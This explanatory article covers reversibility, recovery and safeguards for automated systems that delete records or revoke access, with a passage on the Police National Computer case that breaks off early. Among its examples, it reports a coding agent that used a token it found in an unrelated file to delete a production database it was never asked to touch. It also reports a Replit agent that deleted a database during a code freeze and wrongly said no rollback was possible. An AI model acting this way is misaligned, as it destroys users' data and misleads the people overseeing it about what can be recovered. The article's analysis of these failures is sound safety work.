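# Reversibility and safeguards for automated decisions that delete records or revoke access

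## Automated decisions about records and access

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a resource, or supports the human who makes it. Such systems decide, among other things, which records an organisation deletes and who keeps access to an account, a benefit or a computer network. Some only compare two dates. Others are AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, such as commands that change files, databases or permissions. These systems can delete records or revoke access by mistake, and in some cases nobody can restore what was lost.

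The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains a directive that binds about 97 federal institutions. The directive covers software that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to any technology, from fixed rules to generative AI. It also applies when an officer decides using a score or summary produced by software, because the decision is still partly automated. The guide excludes systems that only apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because they don't replace anyone's judgment. These systems can still delete the wrong file, so any account of deletion and revocation has to include them too.

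### What records and access are for

ISO 15489, an international standard quoted in the Digital Preservation Coalition's guidance for archives, defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset". The oldest use of records is as proof. US law, as reproduced in the Society of American Archivists' glossary, requires federal agencies to keep the records necessary to protect the legal and financial rights of the people their work directly affects. Records also serve as memory. The National Archives' *The Federal Records Act* describes permanent records as documentation of the nation's history, and records in general as a means of holding officials to account. Records also inform later decisions. An older federal definition, *Record (Official Record)*, includes records that help officials and their successors make informed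 judgments.

According to the Digital Preservation Coalition's guidance, a record includes its context (who made it, in which process, and how it relates to other records) and structure (its format and software) as well as its text. People can trust a record only if it is authentic, reliable, complete, unaltered, and possible to find and read. Restoring only the text of a deleted record may therefore not be enough, because a letter recovered without its date, author or link to its case may be legible but useless as evidence.

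The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines access as the ability to use any resource of an information system. Outside computing, the word also covers benefits and services. A tenant whose housing benefit stops has lost access to money, even if every document about the claim is still on file.

A mistake about access can also affect records. Someone locked out of an email account loses the use of years of correspondence, even if the provider still holds it. An administrator who can log in to a database can usually delete from it, so giving that access to the wrong person can lead to lost records.

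Five technical terms recur in what follows.

- **Production data** are the data that a live service runs on; the UK Cabinet Office's *Sandbox Policy* counts live databases, files that users upload and configuration secrets among them.
- **Test data** are invented or anonymised stand-ins that developers use in a separate environment, so that a mistake there does not reach real users.
- A **backup**, in the definition under NIST's *backup* entry, is a copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary.
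- A **credential** is a password, key, token or certificate that proves to a system that its holder may enter (a looser use than in NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, where the word means the data structure that ties an identity to such a proof).
- A **permission** is a setting that determines what the holder may do once inside, for example read a file but not delete it.

Under the Canadian guide, even a small pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Revoking access can mean cancelling a credential, which shuts the holder out completely, or narrowing a permission, which lets the holder keep some access.

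### A scheduled rule, a classifier and an agent

The simplest automated deletion system is a scheduled rule, in which a program runs at set times and removes the entries that meet a condition. Google, for example, reserves the right to delete a personal account and its contents if nobody has used the account for two years. Reading an email or watching a video while signed in counts as use. Accounts with a current subscription or a gift card balance are among those exempt. In *Updating our inactive account policies*, Google undertakes to send several notices before deleting an account, both to the account itself and to the recovery address if the owner has supplied one.

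The weakness of this design is that the condition is only a proxy for what the operator wants to know. Two years of inactivity suggests that the owner has abandoned the account, but the owner may instead be in prison or on military service, which is why Google lets people put an account on hold for such absences. Because the rule works the same way every time, engineers can run it on a copy of the data beforehand and see exactly what it would delete. If they skip that test, a mistake in the rule affects every record it matches.

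A classifier sorts items by scoring how closely they resemble known examples, and it flags any item whose score passes a threshold set by the operator. The chat platform Discord uses one to compare images with known harmful material. According to the company, as reported by Windows Central, the system normally pauses a user's uploads while a staff member reviews the flag, but in 2026 a bug banned more than 8,000 accounts instead.

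Even a classifier without bugs makes some mistakes, and on a large platform a very low error rate can affect many people. If a service checks ten million harmless images a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will flag about 100 of them every day. The operator can reduce these errors by raising the threshold for flagging an image, but then more harmful images will get through. Testing can estimate both error rates in advance, but not which users the errors will affect.

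AI agents are less predictable than deletion rules. Anthropic, whose Claude models many agents run on, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A common example is a coding agent. A developer describes a fault in ordinary language, and the agent reads the files, runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one. Because nobody writes out the sequence beforehand, nobody can check it line by line as they could a deletion rule. An agent can misread the task even when it has a valid credential and every permission it needs. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes one such agent, which deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms.

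Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 agent tool calls from its customers and judged that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. If the 0.8% holds for the whole sample, this small share would still be about 8,000 calls. The estimate is uncertain because Claude labelled the calls, Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and the analysis considered each call in isolation. Whether someone can recover a deleted file, for example, depends on whether a backup exists, and Anthropic had limited knowledge of the systems its customers had built around the model.

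*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that agents can call on a five-level scale of how hard their effects are to undo. It puts 333 in the lowest class, where read-only tools go, and 115 in the highest, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. The exact split deserves little weight, because these are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and when one author reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old. Still, the ratings suggest that the low share in Anthropic's sample reflects what people currently ask agents to do, nearly half of it software engineering, more than any shortage of tools with lasting effects.

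### Four ways to be wrong

An automated system that decides whether to delete records can wrongly delete a record or wrongly keep one. A system that decides on access can revoke it from someone entitled to it, or revoke it too late.

| Error | Who bears the harm | What usually cannot be restored |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting what should be kept | People whose rights or history the record proves; staff who work from it | Content of which no copy survives; the outcome of decisions that staff made without it |
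| Keeping what should be deleted | The people whom the data describe | Confidentiality, once an outsider has read or copied the data |
| Revoking access wrongly | The account holder, claimant or employee, and anyone who depends on them | The time without the account, the income or the tool; deadlines that passed meanwhile |
| Revoking access late | The organisation, and everyone whose data or money the former holder can still reach | Secrets that the holder has read; money that has left; data that the holder deleted and nobody had backed up |

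Reducing the risk of deleting records that should be kept tends to increase the risk of keeping records that should be deleted, and a single British project involved both errors. In 2019 a Home Office team began work on code for the Police National Computer, the main store of UK criminal records, partly to remove records that the law did not allow the police to retain. The underlying change in the law dated from 2003, so the removal of such records had been delayed for well over a decade. When the deletion ran on 9 January 2021, a coding error wrongly deleted 112,697 records of people, according to the UK government's *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (2021).

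The policing minister, Malthouse (2021), told Parliament that May that his department had recovered all of the data. Recovery took months, however, and the reviewers wrote only that it "appears" nobody had come to harm. They also doubted that the team would have noticed the deletions as soon as it did without warnings from colleagues who ran the fingerprint and DNA databases. A missing record can go unnoticed until someone looks for it, and by then a backup may have expired.

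Failing to delete data seems to cause no harm until somebody breaks in. In January 2026 the French data protection authority fined the phone company Free Mobile €27 million after an intrusion into its systems and those of its sister company Free exposed data on 24 million subscriber contracts. The authority faulted the company for weak security and for an incomplete warning email to the people affected. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), the authority's notice of the decision, adds that Free Mobile had kept millions of pieces of subscriber data for too long without justification. The notice does not establish that the intruder took those data. Limits on retention still make sense, because nobody can steal a file that the company has already destroyed, and deleting it after a theft does not remove the thief's copy.

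A person who wrongly loses access generally notices at once and complains, so wrongful revocation is the easiest of the four errors to detect. In principle it is also the easiest to reverse, since an administrator can switch an account back on in seconds. But restoring access does not undo the harm caused while it was off. A claimant may later receive every missed payment but have already lost their flat. Late revocation is harder to detect, because the former holder has no reason to complain and the organisation may not know that an old credential still works. Withdrawing access also does not undo what the holder has already done, as with the deletions of government data at the US contractor Opexus in 2025.

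### The question of stricter safeguards

Organisations have long controlled deletion and access mainly through permissions. They decide which people or programs may perform an action and trust them to perform it properly. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to use a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The same delete command, run with the same credential, does far more harm when no recent backup exists.

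*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of AI agents, states that "the less repairable the action, the more evidence and independent review are justified". Review takes staff time, however, and people who must approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Applying the principle also requires knowing in advance which actions cannot be repaired, and that may depend on a backup that nobody has tested.

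The main candidate safeguards are a delay before the action takes full effect, a copy that allows recovery, and prior review by a human. They do not suit deletion and revocation equally well. Deletion can usually wait. If Google holds an abandoned account for another month, it uses some storage and leaves the account exposed to theft for slightly longer, but the owner has a month to object. Revocation is often more urgent. A day's delay gives a wrongly suspected customer time to explain, but it also lets a dismissed administrator whose password still works use the system for another day.

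## What it means for an action to be irreversible

Suppose an automated system deletes a customer's order history by mistake. If the company has a copy, it can restore the history. Without one, it may be able to rebuild most of the history from invoices, or it may only be able to apologise and offer a refund. People might call any of these fixing the mistake, but the customer gets back the whole history in the first case, most of it in the second and none of it in the third.

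*Restoration* means returning the affected data or permission to its exact earlier state. *Compensation* means making up for an action without restoring the earlier state, for example with a refund or a rebuilt record. An action is *irreversible* if the responsible party can neither restore the earlier state nor adequately compensate for the action with the means and time available.

In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting long database transactions, which hold up shorter ones, into a sequence of small transactions with other work allowed in between. If the sequence fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps. By then, other transactions may have read the results and built on them. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* therefore aims to cancel what the mistaken transaction meant while keeping the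 later work that depends on it, rather than return the database to its earlier state.

Compensation often leaves traces. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives the example of a reversed bank transfer, which restores the original balance but leaves two transfers on the account. The site also counts it as compensation to phone a customer and ask them to ignore a letter already posted.

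Whether compensation is adequate depends on who judges it. Enterprise Integration Patterns observes that the business often decides. Waghmare and Sufi allow a limited difference to remain if the "principal", the actor whose ability to recover is being assessed, accepts it. Neither approach gives the person affected a say. For example, a shop may consider an overcharge settled once it has issued store credit, even though the customer needed the cash for rent.

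### Five classes of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi's scale for rating agents' tools has separate classes for restoration and compensation. The examples below are tools they later tested. Git is a program developers use to keep versions of a project, and a commit is one recorded version.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database |
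| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded earlier state, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Making a commit in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials and availability belong here | Clearing the list of changes that Git will include in the next commit |
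| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect, as with disclosure or destruction without a copy | A query that changes rows in a database |

Each rating assumes that the tool works and does what the caller requested. A call with several effects is classed by the one that is hardest to undo, and a call that the software does not recognise goes into R4. A tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, so a query that changes rows is R4, even though several such queries were reversed in tests after the old values had been saved.

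On this scale, revoking a permission is R3 even if the same administrator could grant it again in seconds. The paper acknowledges that R3 combines cases where recovery needs a human with a blanket rule for access and availability. R3 often overstates how hard it is to restore a permission, but it accounts for the trouble a revocation can cause while it lasts.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those for which compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. It lists creating and deleting a file as inverses, but puts deleting unique data that has no backup in the fourth, irreversible class.

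Zhai and colleagues focus more on users who change their minds while an agent is working than on mistakes. An agent that has only read files can switch to the new instructions, losing almost nothing. One that has already booked a ticket must pay to cancel it, and a settled payment may rule out what the user now wants. They conclude that irreversible actions permanently reduce the outcomes an agent can still reach, and that a more capable model cannot avoid this. Their proof follows directly from how they define the classes, so it is more a reason to classify the tools correctly than a discovery about agents.

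### Who acts, what they saved, and when

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain every value that an agent overwrote without giving the agent a way to restore them. Similarly, an agent may be able to delete a shared folder that only an administrator can recover, so the deletion is reversible for the organisation but not for the agent. The decision about how much freedom to give the agent should depend on what the agent itself can undo. The harm a mistake may do depends more on what the organisation can undo, provided that the administrator learns of the deletion in time.

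The name of an action such as "close tab" is not enough to predict whether a draft can be recovered, because the result depends partly on whether the page saved a copy. In tests, drafts were typed into web pages and the tab was then closed. When the page had saved every change in the browser's local storage, the full draft returned in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. When the page had saved nothing, reopening the closed tab recovered plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a formatted editor. Safari was run differently from the other two, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

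Some ways of undoing an action are available only for a limited time. Databases usually let a program cancel a change with a rollback command until the program commits the change, which makes it final. In one set of tests, the database tool committed each change before it reported back to the agent, so by the time the agent could have noticed an error, it was too late to roll back. The old values could then be restored only if someone had saved them beforehand.

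Delay also gives other people time to act. Microsoft's *compensating transaction* guidance warns that other transactions may change the data between the original operation and the step meant to undo it. If an agent publishes a wrong price and corrects it an hour later, the correction restores the price list, but customers may have ordered at the wrong price, and the shop has to honour or cancel those orders.

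### Recovery experiments

Waghmare and Sufi examined what happens to other people's work when someone undoes an agent's mistake. In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and one of three recovery procedures then tried to remove the edit. The first restored a snapshot of the whole file. The second restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third compared the versions and tried to remove only the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi ran each procedure in four situations on four variants of the file, for a total of 48 observations.

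All three procedures for undoing the agent's edit restored the original file exactly when nobody had changed it since. When a colleague had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four variants. The cautious procedure stopped and left the file alone, while the comparison removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, restoring the snapshot again erased the colleague's work, and the other two procedures stopped without undoing anything. When the system could not save a copy beforehand, it did not apply the agent's edit.

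A test of six existing tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, covered 16 scenarios with two variants each, or 32 observations. The usual way to undo a Git commit is a soft reset, which steps back one version and leaves the files as they are. In ordinary cases this restored everything the test measured. When the commit had completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the reset brought back the files and the earlier version but lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. Someone who relied on the documented undo would have to notice this and set the merge up again.

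The result was worse when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Stepping back one version to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history instead and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was not lost, because the file was still on disk. A simple check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this mistake in both variants.

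In SQLite, deleting a newly created table usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table used for the numbering stayed behind. Because of this minor residue, deleting the table compensates for creating it but does not exactly restore the database, so the tool is in R2. In another scenario, somebody added a row to the new table before the undo. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also destroyed that row.

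A check that compares only the "before" and "after" states would have counted that last recovery as a success. Restoring the exact earlier state can therefore be the wrong goal once other people have started working with the changed data. An undo procedure has to remove the mistake while preserving legitimate later work, and sometimes it must stop and request human input.

These results do not give failure rates, because the scenarios were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery and two variants of a text are not independent trials. The later edits came one after another, so nobody knows how the procedures handle simultaneous changes. None of the experiments involved revoked access. The experiments do establish that an undo command can run without an error and still do damage.

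### Reversibility as a path back

Automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a precise definition of reversibility. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, a set of facts that it adds and a set that it deletes. Applying action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

$$a[s] = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

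Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states $S$ if one sequence of actions, $\pi$, leads back to the start from every state in $S$ where the action is possible:

$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

A small example has a single fact, "Ana may open the payroll file", and two actions, one that deletes the fact and one that adds it. The delete action revokes Ana's permission and is possible only if she has it. Granting the permission again restores the starting state, so the revocation is reversible.

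Granting a permission is harder to undo because it has no precondition, so an administrator may grant Ana a permission she already holds. Revoking it afterwards restores the original state if she lacked the permission before, but otherwise removes access she already had. Because both starting states lead to the same state, no single sequence of actions can restore both. An administrator who has recorded whether Ana had the permission beforehand can choose the right undo, which is to do nothing if she already had it.

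The model contains only one fact, so it does not distinguish between Ana losing access for a second and losing it for a month. A formal proof that an action is reversible covers only the facts in the model.

Undoing an action may be possible but cost too much. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) add costs to the definition of reversibility and allow actions to have more than one possible outcome. An action is *weakly* reversible if some path back to the original state exists from every outcome, and *strongly* reversible if some plan is guaranteed to get back eventually. In both cases, they ask whether the return fits within a budget.

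In the paper's example of a shopping agent, returning a delivered item costs 10 and every other step costs 1. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back into the cart. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it again, at a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it instead of canceling, which raises the total to 12. The item may also sell out before the agent can add it, forcing a new search. The paper assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, so the agent is guaranteed to restore the cart, but no finite budget is sure to cover the cost.

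One study tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Its method certified that 900 had at least a possible path back, but found a guaranteed path with a fixed cost ceiling for only 383 of these. It proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the other 813 (43%), even though every fact and rule in the problems was known. The problems are artificial, so these proportions can't be applied to office software, but an organisation that has to judge its own systems knows much less about them.

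### Measuring what an action cuts off

A yes-or-no test of reversibility treats one lost file and a thousand lost files alike. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a measure that would distinguish between them. They wanted to train agents to avoid unnecessary damage, such as deleting files needlessly while removing a computer virus. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward according to how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

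$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it cannot.

Suppose a folder holds two files, A and B, and an agent can delete files but cannot recover them. The folder has four possible states: both files, only A, only B, or neither. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it deletes A, it can reach only two, "only B" and "neither". The penalty is the share of states it has cut off, which is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both files, it can reach only "neither", and the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives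 the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

Now suppose the agent can recover A from a copy. After deleting A, it can still reach all four states, so the penalty is 0. The paper also uses a version that discounts states by how many steps away they are. With its discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for deleting A is about 0.005 if the agent can recover it and about 0.5 if it cannot.

In a test on a small simulated grid, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The cruder penalty applied in full however the agent moved the box, so the agent pushed it into a corner, where it could not be retrieved. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

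The choice of baseline also matters. In another simulation, a sushi dish travelled along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. The agent no longer had this incentive when they compared the current state with what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent that managed records under the starting-state baseline would have a reason to stop staff from deleting files they are entitled to delete.

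Exact relative reachability is practical only in toy worlds, because the program has to compare every pair of states. The program also had a perfect simulator for predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. Later work has similar limits. *Learning to Undo* (2025) trains an agent to step back whenever an action turns out much worse than expected, and reports over 99.8% fewer falls in a simulation of walking beside a cliff. The agent can step back because the simulator can return it to its previous square at any time, whereas an automated system can't take back an email that a customer has opened.

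### Severity, restored data and remaining harm

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. In the two-file example, the penalty for deleting A is 0.5 whether A is the only copy of a contract or a list of recently opened documents. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then reflect severity as well as reversibility, but people would have to supply the values.

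Waghmare and Sufi distinguish reversibility from severity of harm, since an action may do serious harm before somebody compensates for it. If a hospital's system locks doctors out of patient files for an hour, an administrator can fully restore their access, but a patient may have received the wrong drug in the meantime. Permanently deleting a draft of a shopping list, however, does almost no harm. A rule that considered only reversibility would require stricter checks for deleting the draft than for locking out the doctors.

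A message that someone has read is harder to classify. Suppose an agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, who reads it before the agent deletes the message. The stranger still knows the address. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, sending the message is R4 even though the agent can delete it afterwards. This is a sensible default, but it is stricter than the definition of an irreversible action given above, because some disclosures can be made harmless. If the message had contained a password instead, the owner could change it before the stranger used it, but a customer would have to move house to make a leaked address out of date.

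If a photo program deletes temporary files such as stored thumbnails, no copy may survive, so nobody can restore the exact files. The program can make new ones from the original photos with almost no effort, which is adequate compensation. An old error log cannot be regenerated, so deleting it is strictly irreversible even if the loss is trivial. Files stored as temporary can also be important. If an employee has saved the only draft of a report in a temporary folder, a cleanup rule will delete it along with the thumbnails.

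A system might wrongly suspend an account, and an administrator might restore it a month later with its password, permissions and files intact. For the stored data and settings, this may be exact restoration. But emails sent to the account during that month may have bounced, and an employer who received no reply may have hired someone else. Because outsiders have acted on the changed state, the suspension as a whole fails the conditions for exact restoration. The provider can refund the month's subscription but can't reopen the job. If the administrator had corrected the mistake within a minute, switching the account back on would probably have been enough.

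## Permanent deletion of records

After a delete command, a record usually disappears from view, but the same information stays on other servers, in log files and in backups for days or months. *Soft deletion* means hiding a record or marking it as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a set period. *Permanent deletion* leaves no usable copy of the record, or no key to read a copy. The *recovery window* is the period in which someone can still undo the deletion.

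### From the delete command to the last copy

As a deletion proceeds, the ability to undo it usually passes from the user to an administrator and then to the hosting company, until nobody can undo it. Suppose a dental practice keeps its patient files in a database rented from a hosting company, and a cleanup program wrongly deletes one patient's file.

If the practice's software uses soft deletion, the program only marks the file as deleted, for example with a deletion date, and the software hides the file. A receptionist may be able to restore it from a list of recently deleted items. If not, the software company's support staff can remove the marker. The file remains in the system until a second program erases all files marked more than, say, 30 days ago.

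The second program sends the database a true delete command. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this command only marks the entry as dead, and a later cleanup frees the space for new data. After the command runs, nobody can get the file back through the practice's software. A specialist with access to the raw disk files can sometimes recover it if the database has not reused the space, but this is too unreliable to count on.

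Hosting companies often keep copies of a database on other servers so that the service survives if a machine fails. These servers repeat every change made on the main one, including deletions, normally within seconds. An administrator could save a deleted record only by disconnecting a copy before the deletion reached it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google's copies in other regions did not protect a $124 billion fund's systems from deletion. The fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup with another company.

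A database also writes each change to a log so that it can finish interrupted work after a crash. The log may record that an entry was deleted but not what it contained, so the log alone is seldom enough to restore the entry. But an administrator who has an older backup and every log file since then can load the backup and replay the changes up to just before the deletion. Databases discard old log files quickly unless someone has set them to be archived.

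Without the log files, the administrator can still restore the file from last night's backup, as long as the delete command did not remove the backup too. Some hosting services delete backups along with the original database or disk. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, a post promoting the company's own database tool, cites a case in which an agent deleted a database hosted by Amazon along with its snapshots (saved copies of its earlier states). The hosting company may also keep its own backups in case it loses a whole data centre. Customers often can't see these, and only the company's engineers can restore from them.

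Backups expire as well. If the practice keeps 30 daily backups, each new one replaces the oldest, and a month after the deletion none of them contains the file. After that, the practice can only rebuild the file from sources such as letters to the patient, X-rays sent to a specialist and an insurer's payment records. Rebuilding is compensation rather than restoration, and any note the dentist never sent to anyone is lost.

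Destroying an encryption key can make a deletion permanent much earlier. If the practice encrypts its files, nobody can read them without the key, a secret string of data. Once no copy of the key remains, every encrypted copy of the file becomes useless at once, including those in backups that the administrator cannot reach. Companies destroy keys deliberately because finding and wiping every backup takes a long time. If someone destroys a key by mistake, however, good backups don't help, because the hosting company can't read any copies of the patient's file that it still holds.

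### How much is lost, and for how long

Engineers describe a recovery with two measures. The *recovery point* is the moment to which the data are restored, so changes made after it are lost. The *recovery time* is how long it takes to get the data or service working again. Organisations usually set a target for each, such as losing no more than an hour of data and running again within four hours.

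Suppose the dental practice backs up its database every night at 02:00. At 17:00 on a Friday, a faulty program empties the database. Somebody notices immediately, and restoring the backup takes eight hours. At 01:00 on Saturday, the practice has its database back as it stood at 02:00 on Friday. It has lost 15 hours of data, including all of Friday's treatment notes. It also had no database for eight hours, but it was closed for most of that time.

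If the program had run at 09:00 instead, the practice would have lost only seven hours of data, with hardly any entries because nobody works there overnight. But it would have had no patient files for the whole working day. With the same backup and the same eight-hour restore, the practice can therefore lose mostly data or mostly time, depending on when the mistake happens.

Changes to the setup also matter. All four rows below start with the deletion at 17:00 on Friday.

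| Setup | Data lost | Database back |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backups; noticed at once | 15 hours | Saturday, 01:00 |
| Nightly backups, with log files copied elsewhere every five minutes; noticed at once | About five minutes | Saturday, 01:00, plus the time needed to replay the log |
| Nightly backups; noticed on Monday at 09:00 | 15 hours | Monday, 17:00 |
| Nightly backups, of which the practice keeps only the latest three; noticed on Monday at 09:00 | Everything | Never |

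In the last row, the practice has made three more backups by Monday morning, all of an empty database. The third replaced the only good copy seven hours before anyone noticed the problem.

Recovering a few records can be harder than recovering a whole database, and it may take longer if the deletion is discovered late, whereas everyone notices a total loss at once. If the program had deleted only 200 patients' files, staff would have carried on working, and restoring Friday's backup over the live database would have erased everything they had entered since. The administrator would have had to load the backup onto a separate machine, work out which files were missing and copy them back individually.

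The recovery point and recovery time measure how much data and time are lost, but not whether anyone has lost proof they need. People often need a record as evidence by a particular day, so a patient suing over a botched operation gains little from a file restored after the court has ruled. Proof can also survive the loss of a record if another document will do, and it can be missing without any deletion if no one made a record.

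### PocketOS and its hosting company

PocketOS believed it had lost three months of data, but its hosting company later recovered it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion. He writes that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement of 23 April 2026, which makes the date 24 April.

PocketOS rented its database from Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its developers used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

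The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other command on the account, including deleting production volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and required no confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

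Crane blames Railway for giving every token unlimited power. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, points out that customers could already create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. But these limits control where a token works, and he mentions control over individual permissions only for outside apps that a user has approved. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But PocketOS presumably needed this token to manage the domains of its live service, and a token with access to production might still have been able to delete the volume.

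When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the language model produced it afterwards in response to a question that invited an apology. One of the rules the agent admitted breaking prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user had requested them. The deletion was a command to a hosting company, not a Git command, so following that rule to the letter would not have prevented it.

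Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS's latest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

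Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later, by his account, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. His post says the three months of reservations were gone, which was accurate as far as he could know. Abdelwahab wrote about a day after Crane's post that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane also says the data are back. Accounts that call the loss permanent are out of date.

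Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He adds that the delete command had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems. He does not say which copy his colleagues used. In either case, PocketOS had no way to reverse the deletion that Saturday, but Railway still did.

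Not knowing whether the database would return made the outage worse for PocketOS. If Railway had been able to promise on Friday evening that it would, Crane could have told his customers to keep notes and wait. Instead he put a three-month-old copy into service and began filling the gaps by hand. When the newer database comes back, a company that has done this must merge the two versions without losing the bookings people made in the meantime.

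The recovery window also depended on how a customer deleted a volume. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours but ran deletions made through the API immediately. It has since applied the 48-hour window to both. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, shows the old rule applied to another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. This matched the documentation, but the PocketOS recovery suggests that the documentation did not reliably describe what Railway's engineers could retrieve.

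A hosting company may in turn depend on another one. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline. A backup can therefore be unavailable when a customer wants it, even if nobody has deleted it.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. By his account, it then told him that he couldn't roll back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked.

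Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a recovery, and Railway could not tell Crane for more than a day whether the data could be recovered. In both cases the customer had to decide what to do before anyone knew whether the data still existed. An agent's statement that data are gone is unreliable unless the agent can see all the backups, and it usually can't see the ones the hosting company keeps for itself. The same is true of an agent's assurance that it can undo a deletion, and only a successful restore confirms that the data can be recovered.

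### Nineteen weeks to restore police records

Recovery took much longer after the Home Office mistakenly deleted records from the Police National Computer on 9 January 2021. The program that ran that day was routine housekeeping. The House of Commons' *Police National Computer* (2021), the record of a ministerial statement that month, explains that the process removes data on people the police investigated but took no further action against.

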